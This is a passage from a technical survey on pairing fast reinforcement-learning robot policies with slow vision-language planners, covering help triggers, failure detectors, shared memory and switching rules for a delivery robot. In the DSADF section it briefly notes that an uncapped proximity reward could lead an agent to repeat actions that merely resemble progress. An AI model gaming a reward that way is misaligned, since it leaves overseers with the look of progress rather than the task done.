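where v(a) is 1 for the VLM's move and 0 for the others. Suppose the policy gives each move 25%. The VLM's move then occurs 32.5% of the time and each other move 22.5%. Without a correction, the VLM's move has 1.3 times its proper weight in the policy update.

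The standard correction, called importance weighting, multiplies each sample by π(a)/b(a). In this example, the weight is 0.77 for the VLM's move and 1.11 for the others.

The entropy threshold limits how much the VLM's move can be overweighted. With four moves and normalised entropy above 0.9, no move can have a probability below about 5%, so the VLM's move can have at most about 2.8 times its proper weight. If the VLM chose every move in uncertain states, the moves it did not choose would never occur there, and no weighting could recover their outcomes.

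The return after a move depends on any help the VLM gives the agent later, so the value function estimates the return of the policy and VLM together. The policy may do worse than this estimate once the help stops.

Merler and colleagues treat the VLM's move as if the policy had chosen it and leave the rest of PPO unchanged. They describe no correction, though they suggest that future work could use a better method from imitation learning. The error did not visibly hurt performance on this small map, where all five guided runs succeeded. For a harder task, engineers could add the weights or use an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions chosen by another model.

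High entropy early in training mostly reflects a policy that has learned little, so this experiment doesn't test whether entropy rises when a trained policy enters an unfamiliar environment. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) tested that case with trained PPO agents and a text-only language model in the same game. To imitate an ensemble, the researchers ran each policy 100 times per decision with parts of its network randomly switched off. Their trigger added entropy to disagreement, which removes the distinction between the bollard and the unfamiliar junction.

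On maps of the size used in training, the language model rarely changed a move and brought no clear improvement. Agents trained on 8×8 maps almost never reached the goal on smaller maps on their own, but with a 32-billion-parameter language model they succeeded 95% of the time on 4×4 maps and 58% on 7×7 maps. However, the trigger for calling the language model fired at every step on the smaller maps, so the language model chose every move, with the policy's choice as a suggestion in its prompt. The result therefore doesn't show that the trigger can identify when help matters.

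### Does reward make a policy overconfident?

Maximising reward gives a policy a reason to become certain even when little is at stake. If one action has an expected return of 1.00 and another 0.99, the policy with the highest return chooses the first every time, and its entropy is zero. Designers often add a bonus for entropy. For a single decision with bonus coefficient β, the best probabilities are proportional to

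exp(return/β).

With β at 0.01, the policy gives the two actions probabilities of 73% and 27%. These depend on the small difference in return and the designers' choice of β. They don't measure the chance that either action will succeed.

*Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the entropy of a PPO agent falls during training even when its returns are poor. A policy can therefore become more certain without becoming competent. *ExToken* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning robot models with RL, addresses a related problem. It found that ordinary RL fine-tuning made a VLA's movements increasingly alike while its success rate levelled off too early.

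The most direct evidence from control tasks comes from Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained a PPO agent on levels of the platform game CoinRun where the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running right. The agent could request a move from a second agent that had trained on levels where the coin could be anywhere.

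Entropy and four similar measures of uncertainty all worked worse as triggers than asking for help at random moments. With these measures, the agent rarely asked for help when it met the coin in the middle of a level. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. Random asking probably worked better because some of the help came earlier. A novelty detector that used the policy's internal features did only about as well as random asking.

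To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two triggers for requesting help directly on the test levels. The trigger that received the game image fired at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The trigger that received only the policy's internal features fired at 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. The policy had apparently not learned to represent the coin, since running right was enough to earn the reward. A better formula for uncertainty can't recover information missing from the policy's features, so the delivery robot's trigger should receive the camera image directly.

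*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, supports this advice. It tested 23 methods of deciding when to ask an expert, across 19 games and robot-arm tasks. No method was best in more than 3 of them, and asking at random was among the strongest. In 15 of the 19, methods trained on the test tasks did better with the raw observation than with only the policy's internal information.

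A policy's value function, like its action probabilities, can fail to warn that the policy is likely to be wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a CoinRun agent's value function and policy both failed in unfamiliar levels, in different ways.

Studies of language models suggest that the choice of RL algorithm affects calibration. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict uncertain outcomes, such as the results of biological experiments. GRPO, a popular RL algorithm, made the predictions overconfident, while PPO left them well calibrated. Removing one normalisation step from GRPO fixed the overconfidence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that an entropy bonus reduced overconfidence. These models gave predictions or answers that could be right or wrong, so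 the results may not carry over to a policy that assigns probabilities to movements.

Falling entropy doesn't prove overconfidence either. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that RL lowered the entropy of VLMs even on misleading prompts absent from training, but their accuracy on those prompts also rose. Showing that reward causes more overconfidence than imitation would require training the same network both ways and comparing its confidence with its success in the same unfamiliar scenes, which none of these studies did.

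### Detecting unfamiliar dynamics

A separate detector can monitor the policy. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on an RL agent landing a simulated spacecraft. Several reliably detected corrupted observations, but delayed observations and changes in how actions affect the craft were harder to detect.

Detectors are also hard to test fairly. Many novelty scores rise during a normal episode, so a fault introduced halfway through seems to raise them. A follow-up study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), tested 15 detectors in six environments and found that eight "detected" faults in episodes that had none. Comparing each score with the score at the same moment of a fault-free episode removes this error. This correction reduced one detector's AUROC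 in the earlier study from 0.90 to 0.54.

The best detector in the follow-up reached 0.958. It learns how the state normally changes after each action and raises an alarm when a change is unlikely. Averaging the score over 20 steps improved accuracy but delayed the alarm. On the delivery robot, averaging over 20 ticks could delay the planner call by up to 2 seconds. This kind of detector is better suited to a slipping wheel than to wet concrete, because the robot moves normally until it touches the concrete.

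### Predicting failure instead of novelty

Novelty detectors also raise alarms about harmless changes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested real robots with unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, in the background. Two novelty detectors correctly raised no alarm in only 58% and 54% of the successful runs, compared with 81% for a measure of disagreement within an ensemble of policies.

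Novelty detectors were also weak in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026). Five detectors monitoring the VLA π0.5 had balanced accuracies between 0.54 and 0.64 on familiar tasks and between 0.55 and 0.70 on unfamiliar ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

Training on successes and failures can make a policy's confidence a better predictor of task success. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) trained OpenVLA to raise its confidence in successful attempts relative to failed ones. The AUROC for predicting task success from the model's confidence in its own actions rose from 0.45 to 0.73, while the success rate fell from 58% to 55%.

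*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a separate confidence model. This model learns what successful demonstrations look like, and a simple calibrator, fitted to labelled successes and failures, then converts its score into a probability of success. Handing control to an expert when this probability was low raised task success compared with never handing over.

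The policies in these four studies learned mainly by imitation, but the same approach should suit RL. An RL policy fails many times during training, and the simulator can label every attempt. Engineers would still need attempts by the finished policy, because its mistakes differ from those it made early on.

A detector must also warn early enough. On a set of simulated arm tasks, the method in *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) classified 79% of attempts correctly, with an average detection time of 47% of the maximum episode length. That may leave time to regrasp an object, but not to call a planner before the robot reaches wet concrete 2.5 m away.

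No single signal covers every failure, so some systems combine several. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that checks separately for erratic actions and for consistent actions that make no progress. Only the second check would catch a robot pushing steadily against a closed gate.

Designers can also accept many false alarms to miss fewer failures. Lee, Shin and Ko (2026), in *IROS*, built an indoor navigation robot whose fast system matches the scene to a table of rules instead of using an RL policy. If the scene changes and the rules give no action, or more than one, the robot calls a VLM.

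The trigger called the VLM in every case that humans judged to need it, but also in about 35% of the cases that they judged did not. It agreed with the human judgements in about 72% of all cases, which implies that of every 100 decisions, roughly 20 needed the VLM and another 28 went to it unnecessarily. Each VLM call took 17 to 19 seconds, compared with less than 1 second for the fast system.

The unnecessary calls may cause errors, although Lee and colleagues describe them as a safeguard that only adds delay. The VLM chose the right action in 64.3% of its decisions, while the fast system was right in 87.5% of those it kept. The VLM probably faced harder decisions on average, but unless it is much more accurate on easy scenes, some unnecessary calls will replace a right action with a wrong one.

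## Shared memory and records of competence

Engineers can also estimate the policy's chance of success from its past results instead of its current confidence. The program records how well the policy does each kind of task and consults this record before assigning work. A record of competence is one of several kinds of memory that the two models can share:

| Memory | Example for the delivery robot | Usual writer | Usual reader |
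|---|---|---|---|
| Current advice | "Keep left until the traffic cone" | Planner | Policy |
| History of the scene | Wet concrete outside number 14, seen at 9:05 | Perception software or planner | Planner |
| Progress through the task | Parcel 2 delivered, parcel 3 on board | Program that checks outcomes, or planner | Planner |
| Responses to events | "If a car door opens ahead, slow down and pass wide" | Planner | Event detector and fast model |
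| Record of competence | Kerbs up to 5 cm: 48 successes in 50 attempts | Program that tests the policy, or planner | Program that assigns subgoals |

Current advice soon goes out of date, but the other kinds of stored information can last for minutes or months. Some record things that no camera image shows. *RoboCerebra* (Han, Qiu and colleagues), a set of long simulated household tasks, gives the example of a robot arm that puts a bowl in a microwave and closes the door. The microwave looks the same before and after, so the robot needs a record of its progress. In their system, the VLM keeps its plan and progress in a memory bank, and an imitation-trained policy carries out the steps. In some tasks, objects are also moved partway through, so the stored plan no longer matches the scene.

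### How DSADF assigns subgoals

DSADF, the system that Dou and colleagues built for the games Crafter and Housekeep, uses a record of competence to divide work between an RL policy and a VLM. In Crafter, GPT-4o does the planning, and a 7-billion-parameter VLM carries out whatever the policy can't. A run proceeds as follows:

1. The planner receives the task, a text description of the scene and a hint. It splits the task into subgoals such as "chop tree" and "make iron pickaxe".
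2. The planner reviews its list for missing or impossible steps and writes a corrected one.
3. The program looks up each subgoal in memory to find the policy's proficiency score, p.
4. The program assigns each subgoal to the policy or to the small VLM.
5. The two models carry out their subgoals in the order of the list.
6. If an object that is missing from memory appears near the agent, a VLM issues an emergency instruction, and the agent carries it out immediately.

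The routing rule in step 4 compares the score with a threshold T that the designers choose:

- policy, if the subgoal is in memory and p ≥ T
- small VLM, otherwise.

The scores come from a test after training. The program collects every action that earned a reward and tries each one separately. A VLM then scores each attempt using information such as the starting situation and the steps taken.

The planner also helps to train the policy, because its subgoals form part of the reward:

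R = R_task + 0.5·R_subgoal + 0.2·R_proximity.

R_task is 1 when the agent completes the whole task, and R_subgoal is the number of subgoals it completes. R_proximity is the similarity between a text description of what the last action changed and the text of the subgoal, set to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. If the agent completes "chop tree" and the similarity is 0.8, it earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.66.

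These frequent rewards ease the credit assignment problem, but the formula doesn't limit how often the agent can collect the proximity reward. Seven actions with a similarity of 0.8 would earn a total of 1.12, more than the R_task reward for finishing. An agent might therefore learn to repeat actions that merely resemble progress.

### Results in Crafter and Housekeep

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. On four tasks from training, such as mining iron, DSADF succeeded in 88%, 88%, 97% and 100% of 60 runs. The best of four other RL methods succeeded in 87%, 85%, 95% and 100%. The difference was never more than two runs, but DSADF finished 15% to 34% sooner than the fastest of the four.

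The advantage was much larger on tasks absent from training. Dou and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed:

| Version | Mine a diamond | Craft an iron sword | Attack a cow, with zombies nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68% | 75% | 83% |
| Planner doesn't review its list | 65% | 67% | 83% |
| No small VLM | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| No policy | 22% | 48% | 75% |
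| Small VLM alone | 7.5% | 20% | 45% |
| Policy without the planner | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which the policy had not been trained to make, so the small VLM had to handle that step. The small VLM could attempt every step but was slow and unreliable. Without the policy, runs took 3.4 to 11 times as long. Mining a diamond, for example, took 9,398 seconds instead of 2,768.

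The zombie task gives the best evidence that the emergency instructions help. The policy had trained on all the subgoals but had never encountered a zombie. Removing the small VLM lowered the agent's survival rate from 93% to 79%. The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret, because that version also trained without the planner's subgoal rewards.

None of these versions isolates the effect of the proficiency scores. A simpler rule that sends the VLM every subgoal the policy never practised would also have assigned it the iron pickaxe. The experiments support dividing the work between two models, but they don't show that a graded score divides it better than a plain list of practised subgoals.

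On three short unseen tasks, DSADF succeeded in 92%, 98% and 98% of runs, compared with 55%, 70% and 75% for GPT-4o acting alone. Replacing GPT-4o as the planner with any of three other large models changed success on the longer tasks by at most 9 percentage points. In Housekeep, where the agent must infer where household objects belong, DSADF placed 92.5% to 95.8% of objects correctly, compared with 84.5% to 88.0% for the strongest RL alternative. Housekeep was a milder test of unfamiliar environments because only the combinations of misplaced objects were new.

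Some of the paper's figures conflict. The text gives 58.33% for mining a diamond, while the tables give 68.33%. The zombie task takes 1,279.9 seconds in one table and 679.9 in others. Crafting a wooden sword is listed as both a training task and an unseen task. A success rate of 7.5% is also impossible with 60 runs. Errors of this size would not eliminate the large differences between versions, but they might eliminate differences of a few points.

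The game almost certainly waits for the VLM, because the algorithm takes the next game step only after the VLM answers, and runs are capped by steps (15,000) rather than by time. The times in seconds therefore measure how long a run took to compute and don't show whether an emergency instruction would arrive in time.

### What a stored score leaves out

Dou and colleagues' VLM grades the policy, although a simulator can measure success directly. A VLM might give a high score to an attempt that looked competent but failed at the end. The program could instead run each subgoal many times and record its attempts and successes. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) scores stored lessons similarly, dividing the number of times a lesson helped by the number of times the robot applied it.

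Storing both numbers is better than storing only their ratio, since one success in one attempt is much weaker evidence than 48 in 50. A standard estimate that allows for this is

(successes + 1)/(attempts + 2),

which gives 67% for the single success and 94% for the 48.

Even an accurate count is an average over the scenes in the test. Suppose the delivery robot crosses driveways successfully 98% of the time on dry ground and 20% of the time on ice, and 5% of the tests included ice. The stored score is

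0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 94%.

The program would still assign the driveway to the policy on an icy morning. DSADF has the same weakness because its memory stores one score per subgoal, regardless of the surroundings. "Attack cow" counts as the same subgoal, with the same score, whether or not zombies are nearby.

The emergency rule covers this gap only when the program detects an unfamiliar object. A strip of wet concrete is still "sidewalk" in a text description, so the rule would not fire. Matching by name can also give the slow model a job that the policy could do. If memory contains "cross the driveway" and the planner writes "go over the driveway", an exact match fails.

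DSADF also doesn't revise its assignments during a run. In the published algorithm, a subgoal stays with the policy until the policy completes it, and a failed attempt doesn't lower the score. A better record would count failures as they happen and store results separately for conditions that affect success, such as ice, darkness or a heavy load. But each condition would need its own tests, and rare combinations would have very few tests.

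### Linking a visual event to a stored response

Memory can also contain instructions for situations that leave no time for planning. *Acting by Intent, Reacting by Sight* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) presents ViCoR, a game-playing system in which a VLM writes such instructions for a faster version of itself. The fast version runs with written reasoning switched off and isn't an RL policy.

The slow model creates a stored response, called a reflex, by saving a small image of an object and a short program. A detector searches each new frame for that object and estimates how soon it will reach the player. When its conditions are met, the program produces an instruction, such as "steer left towards the green platform". The fast model receives this instruction and a close-up of the scene with the object's recent path drawn on it, and can then choose an action or do nothing. The system saves images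 from before and after each action, and the slow model uses them to revise the reflex.

The option to do nothing matters because detectors make mistakes. In the shooting game *Wolfenstein 3D*, the detector sometimes mistook gate bars for a guard. When the detector's program fired directly, it acted 98 times and killed nobody. When the fast model checked each scene, 39 detections led to 23 actions, and the agent made 33.3% of the possible progress. The slow model alone made the same progress, so the reflexes neither helped nor hurt progress in this game.

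Across 17 games, ViCoR averaged 80.4% of the target score, compared with 66.5% for the same VLM with visual memory and notes but no reflexes. On the five games that kept running during model calls, ViCoR averaged 43.3% and the VLM without reflexes averaged 25.9%. Most of the other games paused during those calls.

The size of the overall gain is uncertain. Zhou and Zhang also report much lower five-episode averages for six of the games. For the block-stacking game Stack, for example, ViCoR scored 18.7% instead of 93.3%. Using all six lower figures would reduce the overall average from 80.4% to about 71.6%.

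Reflexes can improve quickly with practice. In the low-effort runs of *Doodle Jump*, where a character leaps between platforms, the score rose from 107 in the first episode to 446 in the fifth. Revisions can also make reflexes worse. In the high-effort runs, one revision made a reflex's trigger too narrow, and the score fell from 467 to 61 before another revision raised it to 500. ViCoR saves a copy of its reflexes whenever an episode beats the previous best score, so the slow model can restore an earlier set. However, one lucky episode could make a poor set look like the best, so comparing averages over several episodes would be safer.

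Fast calls took 1.67 seconds on average and slow calls took 25.65. The delivery robot would travel 2.3 m during a fast call, so it would need something quicker. An RL policy could replace the fast model if it were trained to follow the stored instructions and to ignore them when the detector was wrong. Engineers could teach it when to ignore them by including false detections in training.

### Reusing a stored answer

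The simplest way to reuse an answer is to save it with the observation that produced it. The cache in Merler and colleagues' FrozenLake study could do this safely because the map never changed. A delivery robot almost never receives the same image twice. If it looks up saved answers by location instead, it may reuse "pass the van on the left" after the van has moved.

*When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a system that combines a PPO policy with a 2-billion-parameter language model in FrozenLake. PACT stores a whole plan and checks whether the agent is still following it. The language model proposes moves one at a time, and a hand-written simulation of the game predicts where each move leads. If the finished plan reaches the goal without entering a hole, the agent follows it and bypasses the policy. If the agent slips off the path, the language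 model guides it back to the nearest reachable point on the plan, where it can resume the remaining steps.

On maps where moves sometimes slip, PACT reached the goal 93% of the time, compared with 64% for the policy alone. A version of SayCan, which asks for advice one step at a time, reached it 53% of the time while using the language model for about the same share of moves. This supports storing and checking a plan instead of asking for unconnected moves. It's weaker evidence that the language model is needed, because an ordinary search algorithm could probably find a safe path using the same simulation.

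A stored plan can also become invalid while the agent is following it perfectly. Xiao, Ji and Feroskhan (2026), in *ADM-Planner*, built a recycling robot that plans with a language model and moves with conventional controllers. Each plan has a list of the facts it depends on. The program calls the planner again if the plan is finished, if an action fails, or if

changed facts ∩ facts the remaining plan depends on ≠ ∅,

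meaning that the two sets have at least one fact in common. For a delivery to a side door, the remaining plan might depend on the crossing being open and the door being unlocked. A van parking two streets away wouldn't trigger a call, but a notice that the door is locked would. The rule works only if the list of dependencies is complete. If nobody listed "the concrete is dry", wet concrete won't invalidate the plan.

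### Entries that outlive their truth

An out-of-date memory can be worse than none. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, gave language models a written memory of every square on an 8×8 FrozenLake map and then changed some of the squares. About 14% of the entries became false. At every step, the model also received a correct text description of the current map, so it had the information to avoid every hole. The table shows how often the agent died:

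| Model | No memory | Out-of-date memory | Memory after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6 | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

To filter its memory, each model first compared the entries with the current map and removed those that conflicted. This prevented many of the deaths, but no model died less often with filtered memory than with no memory. Memory could add little in this test because the whole map was always visible. A delivery robot can't see round corners, so it would lose useful information if engineers removed all its memory.

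Filtering was also much less reliable when the current map was an image. Sun and Zhang measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 when a model flags all the false entries and no others. With images, scores ranged from 0.887 for Qwen3.6 to 0.067 for GLM-5.1, although GLM-5.1 had done well with text. The tests did not include an RL policy, but a policy that follows a planner's subgoals would act on any mistake the planner made by relying on old memory.

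Xiao and colleagues found that a robot completed more missions when it updated its memory. In a simulation with 14 containers, some of which moved, a robot with a fixed memory of the initial scene completed 62% of its missions. Adding every new observation raised this to 97%, and keeping one current record per object raised it to 100%. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, but keeping single records also cut the text given to the planner by about 96%. These trials used a simple rule instead of the language model, which helps isolate the effect of memory.

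To decide where an object is, their program keeps a score for each possible location. Old scores shrink with age, and a new sighting adds to the score of the place where the object appeared:

new score = old score × exp(−age/β) + source reliability × confidence.

Suppose a parked scooter scored 0.9 at the corner when it was last seen there 10 minutes ago, and β is 10 minutes. The corner's score is now 0.33. If a camera with a reliability of 0.8 detects the scooter by a doorway with 70% confidence, the doorway scores 0.56 and becomes the recorded location. When the robot's own sensors confirm that an object isn't at a location, the program deletes that location immediately.

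### Recording what was tried as what happened

A record can also be false from the moment the program writes it, as with the failed skills in SayCan's history. For example, the delivery robot's program might write "crossed the road" when the policy finishes its commands, even though the robot is stuck against the far kerb. The planner would then send directions for the sidewalk while the robot is still in traffic.

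The opposite error is to leave out something that happened. *LogLook* (Jiang, Tong and Bing, 2026) compared two ways of keeping a record in simulated robot-arm tasks. In one, GPT-6 Astra rewrote a note at every step and could also see its last eight actions. In the other, the program added a line to a permanent log after every action, giving the command and the gripper's measured position and opening. The model could also consult all its earlier notes and choose which images to receive.

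With a conventional motion planner moving the arm, success was similar, at 92.6% with the log and 91.4% with the rewritten note. Many of the failures came from the motion planner. Excluding those, the version with the rewritten note failed 12 of 256 episodes and the version with the log failed 4. In five episodes, the rewritten note left out a completed repetition, so the robot did one too many. In three others, a rewrite lost a fact such as which container hid which cube. The log version also used 43% fewer tokens, mainly because the model received fewer images.

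When a learned policy moved the arm, each version succeeded in 104 of 128 episodes. In most of the episodes where their results differed, the outcome depended on the policy's mistakes, such as closing the gripper on nothing. Better records may therefore bring little visible improvement until the fast policy is reliable. The policy had learned by imitation, but the same would apply to an unreliable RL policy. The simulation waited for each answer, so the test didn't include events that occur while the model is writing.

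A log of commands and measurements doesn't establish that an action achieved its purpose. In *FRAMES* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, a separate monitoring model adds a verdict and an explanation to each record. When the planner selects the same skill again, it can use these records to adjust the skill's settings, but not to change the subtask. This restriction limits the damage from a wrong verdict.

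### When two writers overwrite each other

Running the planner in the background creates a problem that doesn't arise when the models take turns. Suppose the shared record contains "parcels delivered: 2":

1. At 0 seconds, the planner starts a call and reads the record.
2. At 1 second, the robot drops off a parcel, and the program changes the count to 3.
3. At 2 seconds, the planner finishes and writes back the whole record with a new route and the old count of 2.

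The planner's route may be good, but the robot now has a false record of its deliveries and may look for a parcel it no longer has. Database engineers call this a lost update, and a version number on the record prevents it. If the planner read version 7 and the delivery changed the record to version 8, the program rejects the planner's write because it is based on version 7. The program can then merge the new route with the current count, or call the planner again if the delivery made the route obsolete.

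Letting only one component write to each field avoids most such conflicts. In Xiao and colleagues' system, observations can change an object's location, but only the verified result of an action can mark it as delivered. A later sighting can't undo a verified delivery, and the language model can't edit the memory.

### Rules for versions, expiry and invalidation

These failures suggest several rules for the delivery robot's shared memory.

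Each entry in shared memory needs a source, a version number and the time of the observation. An entry that the planner writes at 9:00:02 from a picture taken at 9:00:00 describes the scene at 9:00:00, so it should store the earlier time.

**Set the expiry time by the kind of fact.** Under the earlier formula exp(−Δ/T), where T is a fact's average lifetime in seconds, the chance that the fact still holds falls to q after

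T × ln(1/q)

seconds. With q at 80%, the robot should recheck the gap between pedestrians (T = 3 seconds) after 0.7 seconds and the parked van (T = 10 minutes) after 2.2 minutes. *ProGAL-VLA* (2026) instead keeps 16 objects and removes the oldest when the memory is full. This is adequate for its purpose, which is to smooth out noise over short periods. On a busy sidewalk, however, 16 new pedestrians could push out the only record of wet concrete.

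The robot should treat an expired entry as unknown. If a warning about wet concrete expires, the robot has no evidence that the concrete is dry, so it should look again or call the planner.

The program should delete an object from the shared memory only if the camera had an unobstructed view of its recorded location and found nothing there, because a bollard hidden behind a van, for example, is still present.

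**Correcting an entry should also invalidate everything that depends on it.** *PLACEMEM* (2026), a design for long-running agents, extends corrections to the summaries and stored computations derived from the old entry. If a customer's entrance moves to the side of the building, the program has to discard both the old address note and the saved route to the front door.

*Harness VLA* (2026) stores the steps that solved a task, but locates the objects again from the current image each time it reuses those steps. The delivery robot could likewise remember to press the bell before waiting, but look for the bell at each new house.

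**Each competence score should be recorded with the version of the policy that was tested.** After retraining, a policy may climb higher kerbs but handle gravel less well. The old scores can help decide what to test first, but the program shouldn't use them to assign subgoals until the new policy has repeated the tests. The same applies after a change of wheels, cameras or payload, which can change the policy's chance of success even though its weights stay the same.

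## Who prevails when the two disagree, and how control returns

The planner and the policy can disagree even when their shared memory is accurate. Suppose a bollard stands in the middle of the sidewalk, 2.8 m ahead of the delivery robot. The policy steers left, where there is slightly more room, but the planner's latest answer is to pass on the right because a sign warns of wet paint on the left. The control program needs a rule for settling the disagreement and another for when the decision can change.

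### Advice, selection, override, veto and refusal

| Rule | What the program does | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Adds the planner's preference to the policy's own scores | The policy's score for the left is high enough to outweigh a correct warning |
| Selection | Lets the planner choose among paths that the policy proposes | The planner chooses badly, or every proposed path is bad |
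| Override | Sends the planner's command in place of the policy's | The planner misreads the sign, or someone steps into the path after the camera took the planner's image |
| Veto | Lets the planner block the policy's plan but not replace it | The planner overlooks a hazard, or blocks good plans until the robot is stuck |
| Refusal | Follows the planner unless the policy detects an immediate hazard | The policy doesn't recognise the hazard, or stops for a harmless one |

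A rule that lets the policy prevail risks contact with the paint, because only the planner can read the sign. If the planner prevails instead, the robot could hit a child who stepped out during the last 2 seconds, because only the policy has a current image. A robot can combine the rules by letting the planner choose the side and the policy brake when needed. This still fails when a hazard is close and only the planner can recognise it, as with wet concrete.

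Score Fusion is a form of advice, and ASSCG's "drop" action sets the advice aside.

A slow planner can veto an action only if it has time to check it first. If the planner takes 2 seconds, the delivery robot would have to submit its plans at least 2.8 m before carrying them out, so a veto suits routes and subgoals better than steering commands. Refusing a command from the planner can take effect at the next tick, but the program must also define what the robot does instead, since braking isn't safe everywhere. The planner also needs a record of the refusal, or it may send the same command again.

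Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning*, built a simulated car that treats a language model's directions as advice. The model sends a sequence such as "right, keep, left", and a search algorithm looks for the lowest-cost route. Following the next direction lowers a route's cost, delaying it raises the cost slightly, and contradicting it raises the cost a lot. The researchers used costs instead of fixed constraints so that a mistaken direction could not lead the search into a dead end. However, the algorithm accepts a route only if it has carried out every direction by the time it reaches the goal, so the car can postpone a mistaken "left" but can't skip it.

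The guided car finished about 12% sooner than one with the same controller and no route guidance, and its largest sideways deviation was about 45% smaller. These figures cover only successful runs, and no experiment compared costs with fixed constraints. The controller was conventional, but engineers could add the same costs to an RL policy's path scores.

### Averaging and rapid switching

A program might try to compromise by averaging the two commands. Suppose the policy's path passes 0.6 m to the left of the bollard's centre, written as −0.6, and the planner's path passes 0.6 m to the right, written as +0.6. The average is

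(−0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0,

which sends the robot straight into the bollard, although both original paths were safe. Averaging works when everything between the two commands is also acceptable, as with paths 0.6 m and 0.8 m to the left. It can also fail for speed. If the planner's command is to stop and the policy's is 1.4 m/s, the robot approaches the hazard at 0.7 m/s.

Averaging preferences for complete paths, as Probability Fusion does, avoids this problem. Suppose the policy gives 60% to the left, 5% to straight on and 35% to the right, and the planner gives 35%, 5% and 60%. The averages are 47.5%, 5% and 47.5%, so the robot won't choose straight on. But left and right are tied, and a tiny change in the next image can determine which one the robot chooses.

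Rapid switching between the two sides can have the same result as averaging the commands. The robot reaches the bollard in 20 ticks and moves 3 cm sideways per tick when it steers. If it changes direction at every tick, it never gets more than 3 cm from the centre line. Moving 50 cm sideways takes 17 ticks of steering in one direction, so the program has at most 3 ticks to settle on a side before the robot has to brake.

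### Remedies from switched control

Control engineers call rapid alternation between controllers chattering. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) shows that always selecting the controller that currently looks best can make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own.

The simplest remedy is a minimum dwell time, during which the program can't switch back. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) gives a condition for choosing it. Suppose a switch can multiply the robot's deviation from its intended motion by up to κ, and the active controller then multiplies the deviation by ρ, a number below 1, at every tick. After τ ticks the deviation has changed by a factor of at most κ·ρ^τ, which is below 1 if

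τ > log κ / log(1/ρ).

With κ at 2 and ρ at 0.9, the dwell time must be at least 7 ticks. This minimum keeps the deviation bounded, but it doesn't ensure that the intended path avoids the bollard.

A dwell time can also delay a switch the robot needs, as *Gain-Scheduling Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Nonlinear Systems with Linearized Operating Regions* (2025) acknowledges. If the delivery robot has to stay on the left for 1 second, it travels 1.4 m towards any cyclist who appears there. Emergency braking should therefore be exempt from the dwell time.

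Slow answers make a longer dwell time necessary. In Eslami and Yu's analysis, a system is stable if the average time between switches exceeds

ln ν / (γ − β·delay),

where ν limits how much a measure of the deviation can grow at a switch, γ is the rate at which the controllers shrink it, and β is how much of that rate each second of delay removes. With invented values of 2 for ν, 0.6 for γ and 0.2 for β, the minimum is 1.2 seconds without delay and 3.5 seconds with a 2-second delay. With a delay of 3 seconds or more, no dwell time meets the condition. The formula is deliberately cautious, so a robot that violates it may still be stable.

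Hysteresis, another remedy, sets different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. Let d be the score for passing on the right minus the score for passing on the left. A program that switches whenever d changes sign will chatter near a tie. With hysteresis, it switches to the right only when d rises above 0.2, and back to the left only when d falls below −0.2. If d changes by at most 0.4 per second, at least 1 second must pass between switches. Eslami and Yu prove this bound for a score that changes smoothly. A new answer from a VLM can make the score jump, so a robot that uses both models may need a dwell time as well.

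*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) uses similar ideas with two RL policies on real hardware. One policy moves a cart to swing a pendulum upright, and the other keeps it balanced. An early swing-up policy alternated the motor between −10 and 10 volts so quickly that it broke the cart's wheels in about 2 seconds.

Hard limits on the cart's position and the pendulum's angle proved too restrictive for the handoff. Xu and Tran widened the limits and made the switching signal fall more slowly when the pendulum left the balancing region than it rose when the pendulum entered. The pendulum usually stabilized within 15 to 40 seconds, and the swing-up policy took over again after a hard tap knocked the pendulum down. They did not report measurements comparing different switching rules, so the size of the benefit is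 unknown.

Even a well-timed switch can jerk the robot if the incoming controller starts from the wrong internal state. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) describes a remedy called bumpless transfer, which sets the incoming controller's state at the moment of the switch so that its hypothetical inputs and outputs match the real ones as closely as possible.

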